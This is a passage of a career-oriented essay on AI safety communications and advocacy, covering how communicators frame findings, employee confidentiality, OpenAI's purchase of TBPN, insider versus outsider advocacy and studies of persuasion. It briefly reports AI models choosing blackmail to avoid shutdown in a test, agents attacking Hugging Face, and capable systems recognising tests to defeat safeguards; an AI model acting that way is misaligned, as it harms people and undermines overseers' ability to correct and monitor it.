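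The draft paper includes both the 96% blackmail rate and the conditions that produced it. The researchers check the figures, usually with help from colleagues or outside reviewers. A research communicator then writes or edits a blog post and has to choose an opening. "Leading AI models blackmail people to avoid shutdown" and "in a test that left them few alternatives, most leading models chose blackmail" could both introduce the same data. The lead researcher can correct errors in either sentence, but choosing between them is a matter of emphasis. In its job advertisement, Anthropic assigns that choice to the communicator, who will be "owning the narrative" when a major paper comes out. At most companies, lawyers and senior managers also read the post before publication.

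Reporters often get the paper a few days early, on condition that they hold the story, and can ask a researcher questions. The communicator chooses the researcher and drafts answers to the likely questions. If a reporter asks whether an ordinary office chatbot could do what the paper describes, and a tired researcher says "in principle, yes", that answer may end up as the headline. The social media thread comes last and probably gets the least checking. A caveat in its eighth post is nearly useless, because far more people see the first.

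| Stage | Who checks accuracy | Who decides emphasis | Common distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft paper | Researchers and reviewers | Lead researcher | The title describes the most striking run |
| Blog post | Lead researcher | Communicator, then senior managers | The number comes first and the test conditions come later |
| Press briefing | The researcher who speaks | Communicator, then each reporter | A loose answer becomes a quotation |
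| Social media thread | Often the communicator alone | Communicator | The caveat is in a post few people read |

After that, the employer can't control how others present the finding. Drew Spartz's video about the same study reached 10 million views once its title mentioned murder. A communicator can't prevent such retellings, but can make them harder by putting "invented" in the same sentence as "blackmail", since people who copy a finding usually copy one sentence.

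### Findings that stay inside

Understatement is harder to detect because it can happen before anyone outside the organisation sees a draft. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for very advanced AI, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Another researcher later quit over the alleged suppression of economic research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research and that this research covered disruption as well as benefits.

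Both sides could be right, since a company can publish more research than before and still hold back the most unfavourable findings. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's economics team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. It also noted that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Lehane manages OpenAI's relations with governments and the public, so he has an interest in which findings are published.

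Suppose a team finishes ten sound studies, five favourable to the company and five unfavourable. If the company publishes all the favourable studies and only one of the others, readers see five favourable results out of six. A communicator who checked every published sentence might find nothing to correct. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI does this, because they don't have a list of the studies it began. Applicants for a research communications job can at least ask who can block a paper and whether that person is a scientist.

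Evaluators can face a similar limit when their information comes from a company, as METR did when OpenAI had to approve its June summary.

### From newsroom to communications office

Naina Bajekal began as a reporter in TIME's London bureau, worked at Newsweek and elsewhere, and returned to TIME in 2018. By 2024 she was its executive editor. Roush (2024), in *Executive editor Bajekal departing Time magazine*, reported that she oversaw technology coverage and edited the magazine's list of influential people in AI. She joined Coefficient Giving in July 2024 and is now its director of communications. Coefficient Giving's *Naina Bajekal* describes her team's task as helping to shape how the world understands the organisation's research and grants.

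Part of that task is defending the organisation. Tani reported that critical stories, especially a series in Politico, had bothered the funder, which then hired more people with experience in political communications and changed its name. Bajekal wrote the public explanation of the new name and answered Tani's questions about Tarbell. Her experience as an editor helps her anticipate reporters' questions, though unlike in her old job, she now speaks for one side of the story.

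Bryan Walsh made a similar move in August 2026, from senior editorial director at Vox to senior editor and writer at Coefficient Giving. Walsh had spent 15 years at TIME and written a 2019 book on existential risks, including AI (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*). His new title suggests he will spend more time on articles than on answering the press. His long interest in the subject makes it less likely that the money changed his views, though people may still read his old articles differently.

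OpenAI has hired more from technology and government. Wong came from Apple, and the person who took over product and research communications in 2024 had worked at Twitter. A reporter applying to an AI company will compete with people who have launched products or handled a crisis for a minister or a chief executive.

Returning to reporting is possible but awkward. Most newsrooms would keep a former communicator off stories about the old employer for some time, and the confidentiality agreement would still apply. Someone leaving Anthropic would be unable to cover one very large company and would have to sell or disclose any remaining shares. Someone leaving Coefficient Giving might face wider restrictions, because its grantees appear in so many stories about AI safety that an editor could reasonably assign a different beat. Sources may also wonder whose side the reporter is on. A move back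 would usually mean a large pay cut too, which is hard for someone used to a salary of $255,000. A reporter who may want to return would be better off in a job that carries a byline, as Walsh's seems to, than as a spokesperson whose name is attached to the employer's denials.

### What employees may say

Confidentiality clauses forbid employees from revealing private information, and usually still apply after the job ends. Approval rules require employees to clear articles, talks or interviews with the employer first. Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism of the employer, even when it is true and based on public facts, so they are especially damaging to anyone who might later become a journalist or campaigner.

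In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's shares. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, the company replied, "This statement reflects reality." It soon released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause.

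That did not free them to discuss private information. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few details. The complaint is understandable, but people bound by confidentiality can't easily give the details that would make their warning convincing.

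SB-53 has since added protection for employees in certain safety roles who report serious dangers, but press officers and editors are unlikely to qualify. If one of them learned that the company had hidden a dangerous test result, they would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct to the authorities or to a manager. Neither law clearly protects employees who take their concerns to a reporter.

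More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. But in early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, one of whom had coined the term "pacing" for such a slowdown. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they believe the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once.

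Korbak's case is the closest to a communicator's position. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation. He said the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing company secrets. Wang said she was fired over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

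OpenAI said publicly that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right, though an employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a breach private. Even so, someone whose job is to pass information to outsiders needs a written rule about what they may share and who can approve it, because spoken permission is little help in a dispute.

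Before signing, an applicant should ask for the exit agreement as well as the contract. They should look for a non-disparagement clause, any link between silence and shares, and limits on personal writing. (What happens to people who resign publicly is a matter for a later section.)

### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a three-hour weekday live show about technology and business. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, both former start-up founders, launched it as a weekly podcast in October 2024. It had 11 staff and about 70,000 viewers an episode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. The Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, while Frankel (2026), in *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN*, gave $100–125 million. Even $100 million would be about $1,400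 per viewer, and four times the total Tofel counts in OpenAI's grants to American newsrooms.

OpenAI (2026) promised in its announcement that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. It also said that the show would report to Lehane, and that the hosts would help with the company's communications and marketing when off the air. The post of communications chief was vacant, according to Fortune (2026), and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had been overseeing the department, though several news reports gave Lehane that title. But Lehane's work is closely related to communications, and few executives have more reason to care what a popular show says about OpenAI.

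Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us" (Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026)). Lehane made a more practical argument in Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), saying that the show will be more effective the more people recognise it as independent. OpenAI pointed out in its newsletter, as quoted by the radio station WDEZ, that large companies have long owned news organisations, as Bloomberg LP owns Bloomberg News. Bloomberg is a poor precedent, since Bloomberg News has a tradition of not investigating its founder.

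The Decoder replied that an outlet reporting to a company's communications department can't be independent, because the company pays the salaries and can replace the staff. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Michigan Public (2026) that owned media serve their owners' goals, but that viewers may leave if a show looks like public relations. Some evidence for this comes from Future, a publication that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2021 and that closed in less than a year and a half (Futrelle, 2026, *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*). But this is only one case, and Future started without an audience, whereas TBPN already had one.

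TBPN also had less independence to lose than a newspaper would, since viewers could not rely on it for hard questions about OpenAI even before the sale. TheWrap's *The Media Front* describes the show's approach as "boosterish", and Coogan said on air that it was "never in the scoop industry". He has known Altman for about 13 years, and Altman invested in his first company.

The strongest reason to doubt the promise is financial. OpenAI closed the show's advertising business, which had made about $5 million in 2025 and expected more than $30 million in 2026. Until then, Coogan and Hays could have offended OpenAI and still paid their staff, but now all their money comes from the company they are supposed to be free to criticise. A contractual promise offers some protection, but OpenAI and TBPN have not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell who would decide whether OpenAI had broken it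 or what the hosts could do about it.

The day after the purchase, Simo, who had championed it and announced the promise, said she was going on medical leave. In June Coogan and the show's president, Dylan Abruscato, were giving interviews about its success, and in November Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026), a guide for publicists who want to place guests, still described a three-hour weekday broadcast reporting to Lehane. The show's survival is weak evidence of its independence. A better test would compare the six months before the sale with the six months after, counting how often critics of OpenAI appeared and how much time the show gave to bad news about the company compared with similar news about its rivals.

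A producer who joins TBPN now works for OpenAI, however much freedom the hosts have on air. The experience may help them get another communications job, but a newspaper editor would want to see work that OpenAI would not have liked.

### Should safety communications come from inside a company?

The best argument for working inside an AI company is access. AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and the Anthropic Institute says part of its mission is to reduce that gap. An inside communicator can read a draft months before publication, question the researchers directly and get a misleading sentence changed, while an outside critic can only object afterwards. The company's statements also reach more people than almost any nonprofit's.

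Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic released its study of blackmail by AI models even though its own model had one of the highest rates. Publishing may have been easier because rivals' models did the same thing, and stories about a model capable of scheming also suggest that it is powerful. But outside researchers and journalists could then examine the study, and someone had to explain it accurately.

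A communicator has little power over the most important decision, which is whether to publish a bad result at all. A careful writer can also make a company look more open than it is, because readers who find its blog posts honest and well written may trust it about the things it leaves out. Most communications jobs at AI companies aren't about safety, so a person who takes a job launching features in the hope of transferring to alignment research could spend years advertising products.

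If a safety-minded applicant turned down a communications job at an AI company, someone else would usually take it. This weakens the case for joining, because the applicant adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, and also the case for staying away, because refusing hardly slows the company. The difference is likely to be largest in research communications, where a writer who understands the experiment can catch errors that a general publicist would miss, and smallest in corporate messaging, where senior executives have already decided what to say.

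Nonprofits and evaluators offer more freedom to criticise the companies but less access, and many depend on one large donor or on companies' cooperation. A writer who mainly wants to tell the public about dangers that companies would prefer to keep quiet has more freedom to do so there or in a newsroom. A company job can make sense for someone who mainly wants to explain technical work accurately, if the researchers have the final say on facts. Candidates can check this at interview by asking the hiring manager to name a result that hurt the company and show how the team announced it.

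## Insider and outsider advocacy compared

Safety communicators at AI companies accept limits on what they can say in exchange for access, and many advocates make a similar bargain with governments. These insiders keep officials' trust and ask for things those officials could plausibly agree to. Outsiders give up some access to speak freely, and try to change what decision makers fear or want.

### How each approach works

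*The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) describes how insiders build trust with officials. Charbel-Raphael, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), at first found this work "slightly distasteful". In early meetings the advocate mostly listens, learns what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject has little to do with severe risks. The advocate might point out, for example, that a measure is politically safe because another official document already uses the same language. Weeks or months later the official calls with a question closer to the advocate's real concern, and by then the two trust each other enough to talk frankly. About 70% of CeSIA's work, such as memos and letters for a single policymaker, is invisible to the public.

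Insider advocacy often produces small changes to official texts. The G7 countries launched a questionnaire on safety practices that AI companies answer publicly, and CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. UNESCO's draft report on red lines for AI covered forbidden uses of AI but not dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves, and CeSIA wrote the missing section.

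Outsiders influence politicians through the public. A newspaper story or a few hundred phone calls can make it politically risky for a minister to do nothing, or show that acting would be popular. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that politicians care little about the 5,000 votes in a movement, but treat its members as a sign of what many other voters think.

Public opinion helps insiders too. In a CeSIA poll, French people backed red lines for AI by nine to one, and CeSIA cites the result to assure political advisers that they can safely push for a measure. One of Charbel-Raphael's colleagues suggests that outside pressure may have made the insiders' successes possible. Charbel-Raphael partly agrees, but says someone still had to act on the opportunities it created.

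How blunt an advocate can be depends partly on how many officials there are to approach. Suppose one official in five stops taking an advocate's calls after an alarming first meeting. An advocate who briefs 150 legislators would lose 30 and still have 120. In a government where four advisers decide AI policy, the advocate would have a 59% chance of losing at least one, and that adviser talks to the other three. In France, the offices of the president and prime minister and a few ministries make most of the decisions about AI. This is one reason Charbel-Raphael doubts that CeSIA should copy the British group ControlAI, which briefs members of parliament. But an adviser can lose their job after the next election, and the advocate then has to start again.

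### Private meetings and radical demands

Some groups use insider methods, such as private meetings, to make the radical demands associated with outsiders. ControlAI, for example, wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez (2025) describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. The meetings were private, but ControlAI's staff also ask each parliamentarian to support binding regulation publicly, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

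The table separates three things that people often conflate: whom a group works through, how visible its work is, and how much it asks for.

| Organisation | Works mainly through | Visibility | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | Ministers' advisers and international bodies | Mostly private, with some public campaigns | Additions to official texts, international red lines |
| Redwood Research | Staff at AI companies | Private conversations and published research | Safety measures cheap enough for companies to adopt |
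| ControlAI | Legislators and the public | Private briefings, public statements and advertising | Binding rules to prevent superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Volunteers, voters and legislators | Mostly public | A halt to the race towards superintelligence |

PauseAI is the clearest outsider of the four, but it also prepares its members for private meetings. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, participants at its 2026 conference made signs and protested, but also received lobbying training and met politicians.

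The word "radical" can refer to a group's demands or to its tactics. Meeting PauseAI's demand would stop the most valuable work of several very large companies, but its tactics, such as marches, letters and meetings, are ordinary. A group with modest demands could still use radical tactics, such as blocking a motorway.

### The argument for working as a moderate

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris argues that modest aims help keep a person's thinking honest. He works at Redwood Research on safety measures that an AI company could adopt on a small budget, so most of the people he needs to persuade know a lot about AI and their own company. They notice if he bluffs. When they reject an argument, he can find out why and look for better evidence, and he can see whether they eventually do what he asked. Campaigners for a pause mostly address politicians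 and the public, who know less and whose attention they first have to win. Shlegeris thinks these campaigners have less reason to get the details right, and that many become sloppy and repeat slogans.

He says this doesn't show that moderates have the better strategy, and he agrees that people who work with AI companies can become too friendly to them. He wrote the essay in about 20 minutes, and it prompted a long argument.

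Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates tend to choose beliefs because they sound reasonable. His main example was a 2020 forecast from Open Philanthropy that gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI. Other commenters answered that the forecast also gave roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and that a person can hold alarming beliefs and still make modest requests. The second answer is a good one, because Shlegeris was defending a moderate way of working rather than moderate beliefs.

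Another commenter compared Shlegeris to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is easier to find out which cheap measures a company would accept than how to change the way the world governs AI, so the first question naturally brings clearer answers. Company staff also test arguments against their own assumptions, and an advocate who talks to them every week may get the technical details right while gradually accepting that the race itself can't be stopped. Together, these objections suggest that Shlegeris's method works best when company staff have no strong interest in the answer, though neither disproves what he says about knowledgeable audiences.

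A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning disputed the description of radicals. They said that a recent PauseAI campaign was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and that the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer also reported struggling to get two-way conversations with people at the leading companies. That supports Shlegeris's main point, although campaigners could partly make up for the lack of such conversations by asking well-informed opponents to criticise their claims before publishing them.

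When someone asked what working as a moderate had achieved, Shlegeris pointed to AI companies' research on "control", ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Google DeepMind's safety plan includes some of it. A sceptic thought the idea so obvious that companies would have taken it up anyway. Shlegeris believes Redwood's work made a big difference to the companies' plans, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

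### Do insiders censor themselves?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks many insiders hide what they believe for no good reason. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that they personally were more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, and thought it could start within three years.

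An anecdote about one unnamed politician is weak evidence, so Soares also describes the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. These responses show that some powerful people will listen to a blunt warning but still see a political risk in repeating it.

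Soares and a friend who helped draft California's vetoed SB-1047 drew opposite lessons from its failure. Soares had advised the drafters to state the danger of extinction openly and ask for stronger rules. The friend thought the veto showed this advice was wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares replied that politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a young industry, and that asking for annual reports looks odd coming from people who expect everyone to die.

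A milder bill, SB-53, became law a few months after Soares published his essay. That supports the friend's case if the aim was to pass some bill, but it doesn't show whether a franker campaign would have won a stronger law, because nobody tried one.

ControlAI tried a franker approach in its British campaign. Alfour (2026), who originated the campaign, writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding rules on superintelligence, but the group raised both anyway. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 had backed the campaign. Alfour concludes that worries about respectability have kept safety groups silent for a decade, while AI companies got a head start.

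If the experts did make that prediction, the result is good evidence against it, but it is weaker evidence against moderates in general. A critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the supporters (the rest sit in the House of Lords or the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) and noted that signing a statement is easy for a politician. Passing a law that prevents companies from making a lot of money would be much harder. Alfour replied that ControlAI intends to ask for harder things step by step.

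Insiders admit to some self-censorship. CeSIA once took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, and its head now thinks that was a mistake. About ten civil society groups sent an international consultation a joint paper that named no specific risk, though most of them had publicly called for red lines on AI. They hoped the paper would gain them access and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own paper.

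Such caution is reasonable in a first letter to an official who has never heard of the subject. It becomes a problem if the frank conversation never follows, and an insider who depends on the official's goodwill will always have a reason to put it off. Charbel-Raphael suggests getting around this by inviting the official to an event where somebody else says the alarming part. AI Safety Connect has done this at side events during the international AI summits, and some policymakers left shaken.

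Charbel-Raphael measures success partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour objects that officials cite what they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that officials have influenced the advocate rather than the reverse. To tell the difference, an advocate could write down before each consultation which recommendations officials currently reject, and count only citations of those.

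Part of the disagreement is technical. Insiders tend to think that many imperfect safeguards, such as audits, incident reports and monitoring, can add up to good protection. If each of four safeguards misses a dangerous system 30% of the time, and they fail independently, all four will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). But a very capable system might defeat all four by the same means, such as recognising when it is being tested. In the worst case, the four together would miss it 30% of the time, as often as one alone. Someone who expects safeguards to fail independently therefore has good reason to spend a year getting one more reporting rule into a code of practice, while someone who expects them to fail together will see that year as largely wasted.

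### Does a radical group help moderate ones?

Campaigners often say they make moderates look reasonable. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. It can be positive if moderates gain by comparison, or negative if people blame the whole movement for what the extreme groups do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about one campaign group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a second, moderate group, described identically to everyone.

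In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years (a moderate demand) or to end all fossil fuel use within one year (a radical demand). Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The animal rights experiment had a similar design. The table gives average support for the second group. The two experiments used different scales, so the columns can't be compared.

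| First group's demands | First group's tactics | Support for the moderate group, animal rights | Support for the moderate group, climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the radical group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose in both experiments, from 5.01 to 5.25 and from 69.3 to 73.2 with the two kinds of demand combined. People saw the moderate group as less extreme and identified with it more. The gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers differ). In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced the radical group's own support by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderate group gained.

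Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements.

The paper also warns that its method favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast stronger. With more time in between, people might remember only that "animal rights activists" had thrown blood at lorries. The experiments also did not include an opponent telling people that the two groups were the same.

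### The Just Stop Oil surveys

Researchers have also studied the effect outside an experiment, during a real protest. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto its gantries. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reported surveys from before and after the protest. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 British adults three days before the protest and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards.

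Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is consistent with a positive flank effect. Greater awareness did not go with more support for climate policies, and the relationship was slightly negative, though this could easily be due to chance. There were also signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked moderate climate groups becoming less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about the protesters.

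The surveys had no comparison group, since nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil. The United Nations climate summit COP27 was also in the news that fortnight, and someone who began to follow climate news because of it might have noticed the protesters and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other. Social Change Lab answers that news of the summit should also have raised support for climate policies, but awareness of the protesters was related to support for Friends of the Earth and not to support for those policies. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

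The published figures also imply a small effect. Awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures use the survey's own scales, the protest accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or about a third.

Other research on climate protest fits this pattern. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes an earlier poll in which only 18% of people supported Just Stop Oil's actions. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that in one experiment, extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change than moderate protests did, but reduced support for the activists. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* found that the group got a lot of media attention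 but had limited success beyond that. Radical tactics therefore seem to harm the activists more than the cause, and a moderate group may benefit slightly.

### How far this applies to AI

The experiments give little evidence that PauseAI or Yudkowsky helps moderates. Both have radical demands and lawful tactics, as in the third row of the table, and radical demands alone made no reliable difference to support. The effect came from tactics such as property damage, which the AI safety movement rejects. Demands for a pause might still help moderates in ways the experiments didn't measure, for example by giving a legislator a more drastic proposal to compare with a reporting rule during negotiations.

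The two climate groups in the British study were also easy to tell apart. Leicht, who opposes building a popular AI safety movement, argues that moderates gain only when the public sees them as clearly separate from the protesters. But few people can tell one AI safety organisation from another, and many of these organisations share funders, so an opponent could easily present them as one campaign. Leicht also fears that politicians will dismiss real public concern as something wealthy donors paid for, as David Sacks has already tried to do. Social Change Lab agrees that the positive effect may depend on a large movement with clear divisions.

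AI protests are also much smaller. PauseAI describes a march of 300 people in London as the largest AI safety protest so far, while 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. A protest that few people notice can hardly change how they see other advocates. These studies also all measured public opinion, whereas an insider at CeSIA depends on the trust of a few officials, who may react quite differently from survey participants when a group with a similar name appears in the news.

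### Violence and law-breaking

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The same article says the Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn down" the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want the work shut down.

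80,000 Hours calls violence and law-breaking for the cause immoral and ineffective, and notes that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz also insist on lawful means. The evidence on whether peaceful law-breaking works is less clear, since Friends of the Earth seems to have gained slightly from an illegal blockade. But the blockade didn't raise support for climate policy, and the protesters risked prison. These studies give AI groups no reason to copy the protesters.

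### Daily work, temperament and changing sides

An insider spends much of the day reading official drafts, writing notes that will never be made public and waiting for replies. Email, direct messages and conversations matter more than posts. CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn account and found most likes came from people already in the AI safety community. An outsider has more contact with strangers. PauseAI's local organisers run stalls at festivals and keep contacting the same representative until they get a meeting. They share sample emails, and an experienced volunteer may come along to a newcomer's first meeting with a politician.

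Charbel-Raphael recommends insider work to people who would enjoy being consultants, which means listening and helping with somebody else's agenda. It would frustrate someone who can't go months without raising their main concern. Outsiders can raise theirs immediately, but they have to put up with hostility and simplify their message for people who will give it half a minute. Temperament isn't always decisive. A volunteer organiser commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* felt unsuited to advocacy in both character and skills, but carried on because so few people were doing it.

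Neither insiders nor outsiders get reliable feedback. The same volunteer found the measures of success vaguer than in a day job in IT automation. Outsiders can count press mentions, marchers or signatures without knowing whether a decision changed. Insiders sometimes see their own sentence in an official document, which is more definite evidence, but they may not know whether the officials would have written something similar anyway. Charbel-Raphael suspects that funders give too little to insider work because they can't see it. Shlegeris probably gets the clearest feedback of anyone discussed here, because he asks companies for specific measures and can see whether they adopt them.

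Insiders are more exposed to a change of government. Charbel-Raphael expects much of CeSIA's international strategy to stall if the US refuses to cooperate until 2028. Outsiders can keep campaigning under a hostile government and may find it easier to recruit.

80,000 Hours' view that it is easier to move from government into advocacy than back again is plausible, though it gives no figures. Campaign groups look for government experience, whereas government employers look through applicants' social media and may doubt that someone who has spent three years attacking a policy could carry it out impartially. The difference is probably smaller for an advocate who has mostly worked in private than for one who has led protests. (A later section deals with what public advocacy does to a person's chances elsewhere.)

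Changing methods without changing employer is easier. Charbel-Raphael started with blunt briefings and moved towards private advice, while Soares and Yudkowsky turned to public campaigning after years of treating it as a distraction. Someone undecided could spend a year in a legislator's office to see how officials respond to both kinds of advocate, though they would have to say little in public about AI risk during that time.

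## Evidence that the work changes opinion or policy

Most people who take these jobs hope to change public opinion or the law, but few can find out whether they have. A public campaign can produce a law only if people believe its message and care enough for politicians to notice and act differently as a result. Researchers have run good experiments on belief, but they know less about what turns a belief into a political priority, and very little about whether campaigners deserve credit for any particular law.

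### Do messages change what people believe?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from what they read.

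The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These shifts are small, but the participants read only a few headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings of present harms. They tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for the number of tests to reduce the risk of mistaking chance results for real effects.

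| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| How likely they are (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
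| How serious they would be (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals forget about bias or job losses. But participants answered straight after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up survey to test whether even the main effect lasted.

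*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did survey participants again later. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy took part. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and that government should protect workers. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed an effect half the original size, but most of the effect had probably gone. A newsletter or a regular news programme might do better because it reaches the same people every week, but neither team tested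 this.

Making the threat seem closer doesn't necessarily persuade people. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on 2,440 American adults. They told some that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. Support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. Only the people given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because they found that date more believable.

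Specific information about a harm can have a larger effect. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 people in which evidence of long-term damage to children's quantitative skills moved beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations. People who had thought AI tools were good for these skills now thought unrestricted use was harmful. Their own demand for the tools did not fall, but they became more supportive of restrictions on everyone. An advocate who wants a law would count that as success.

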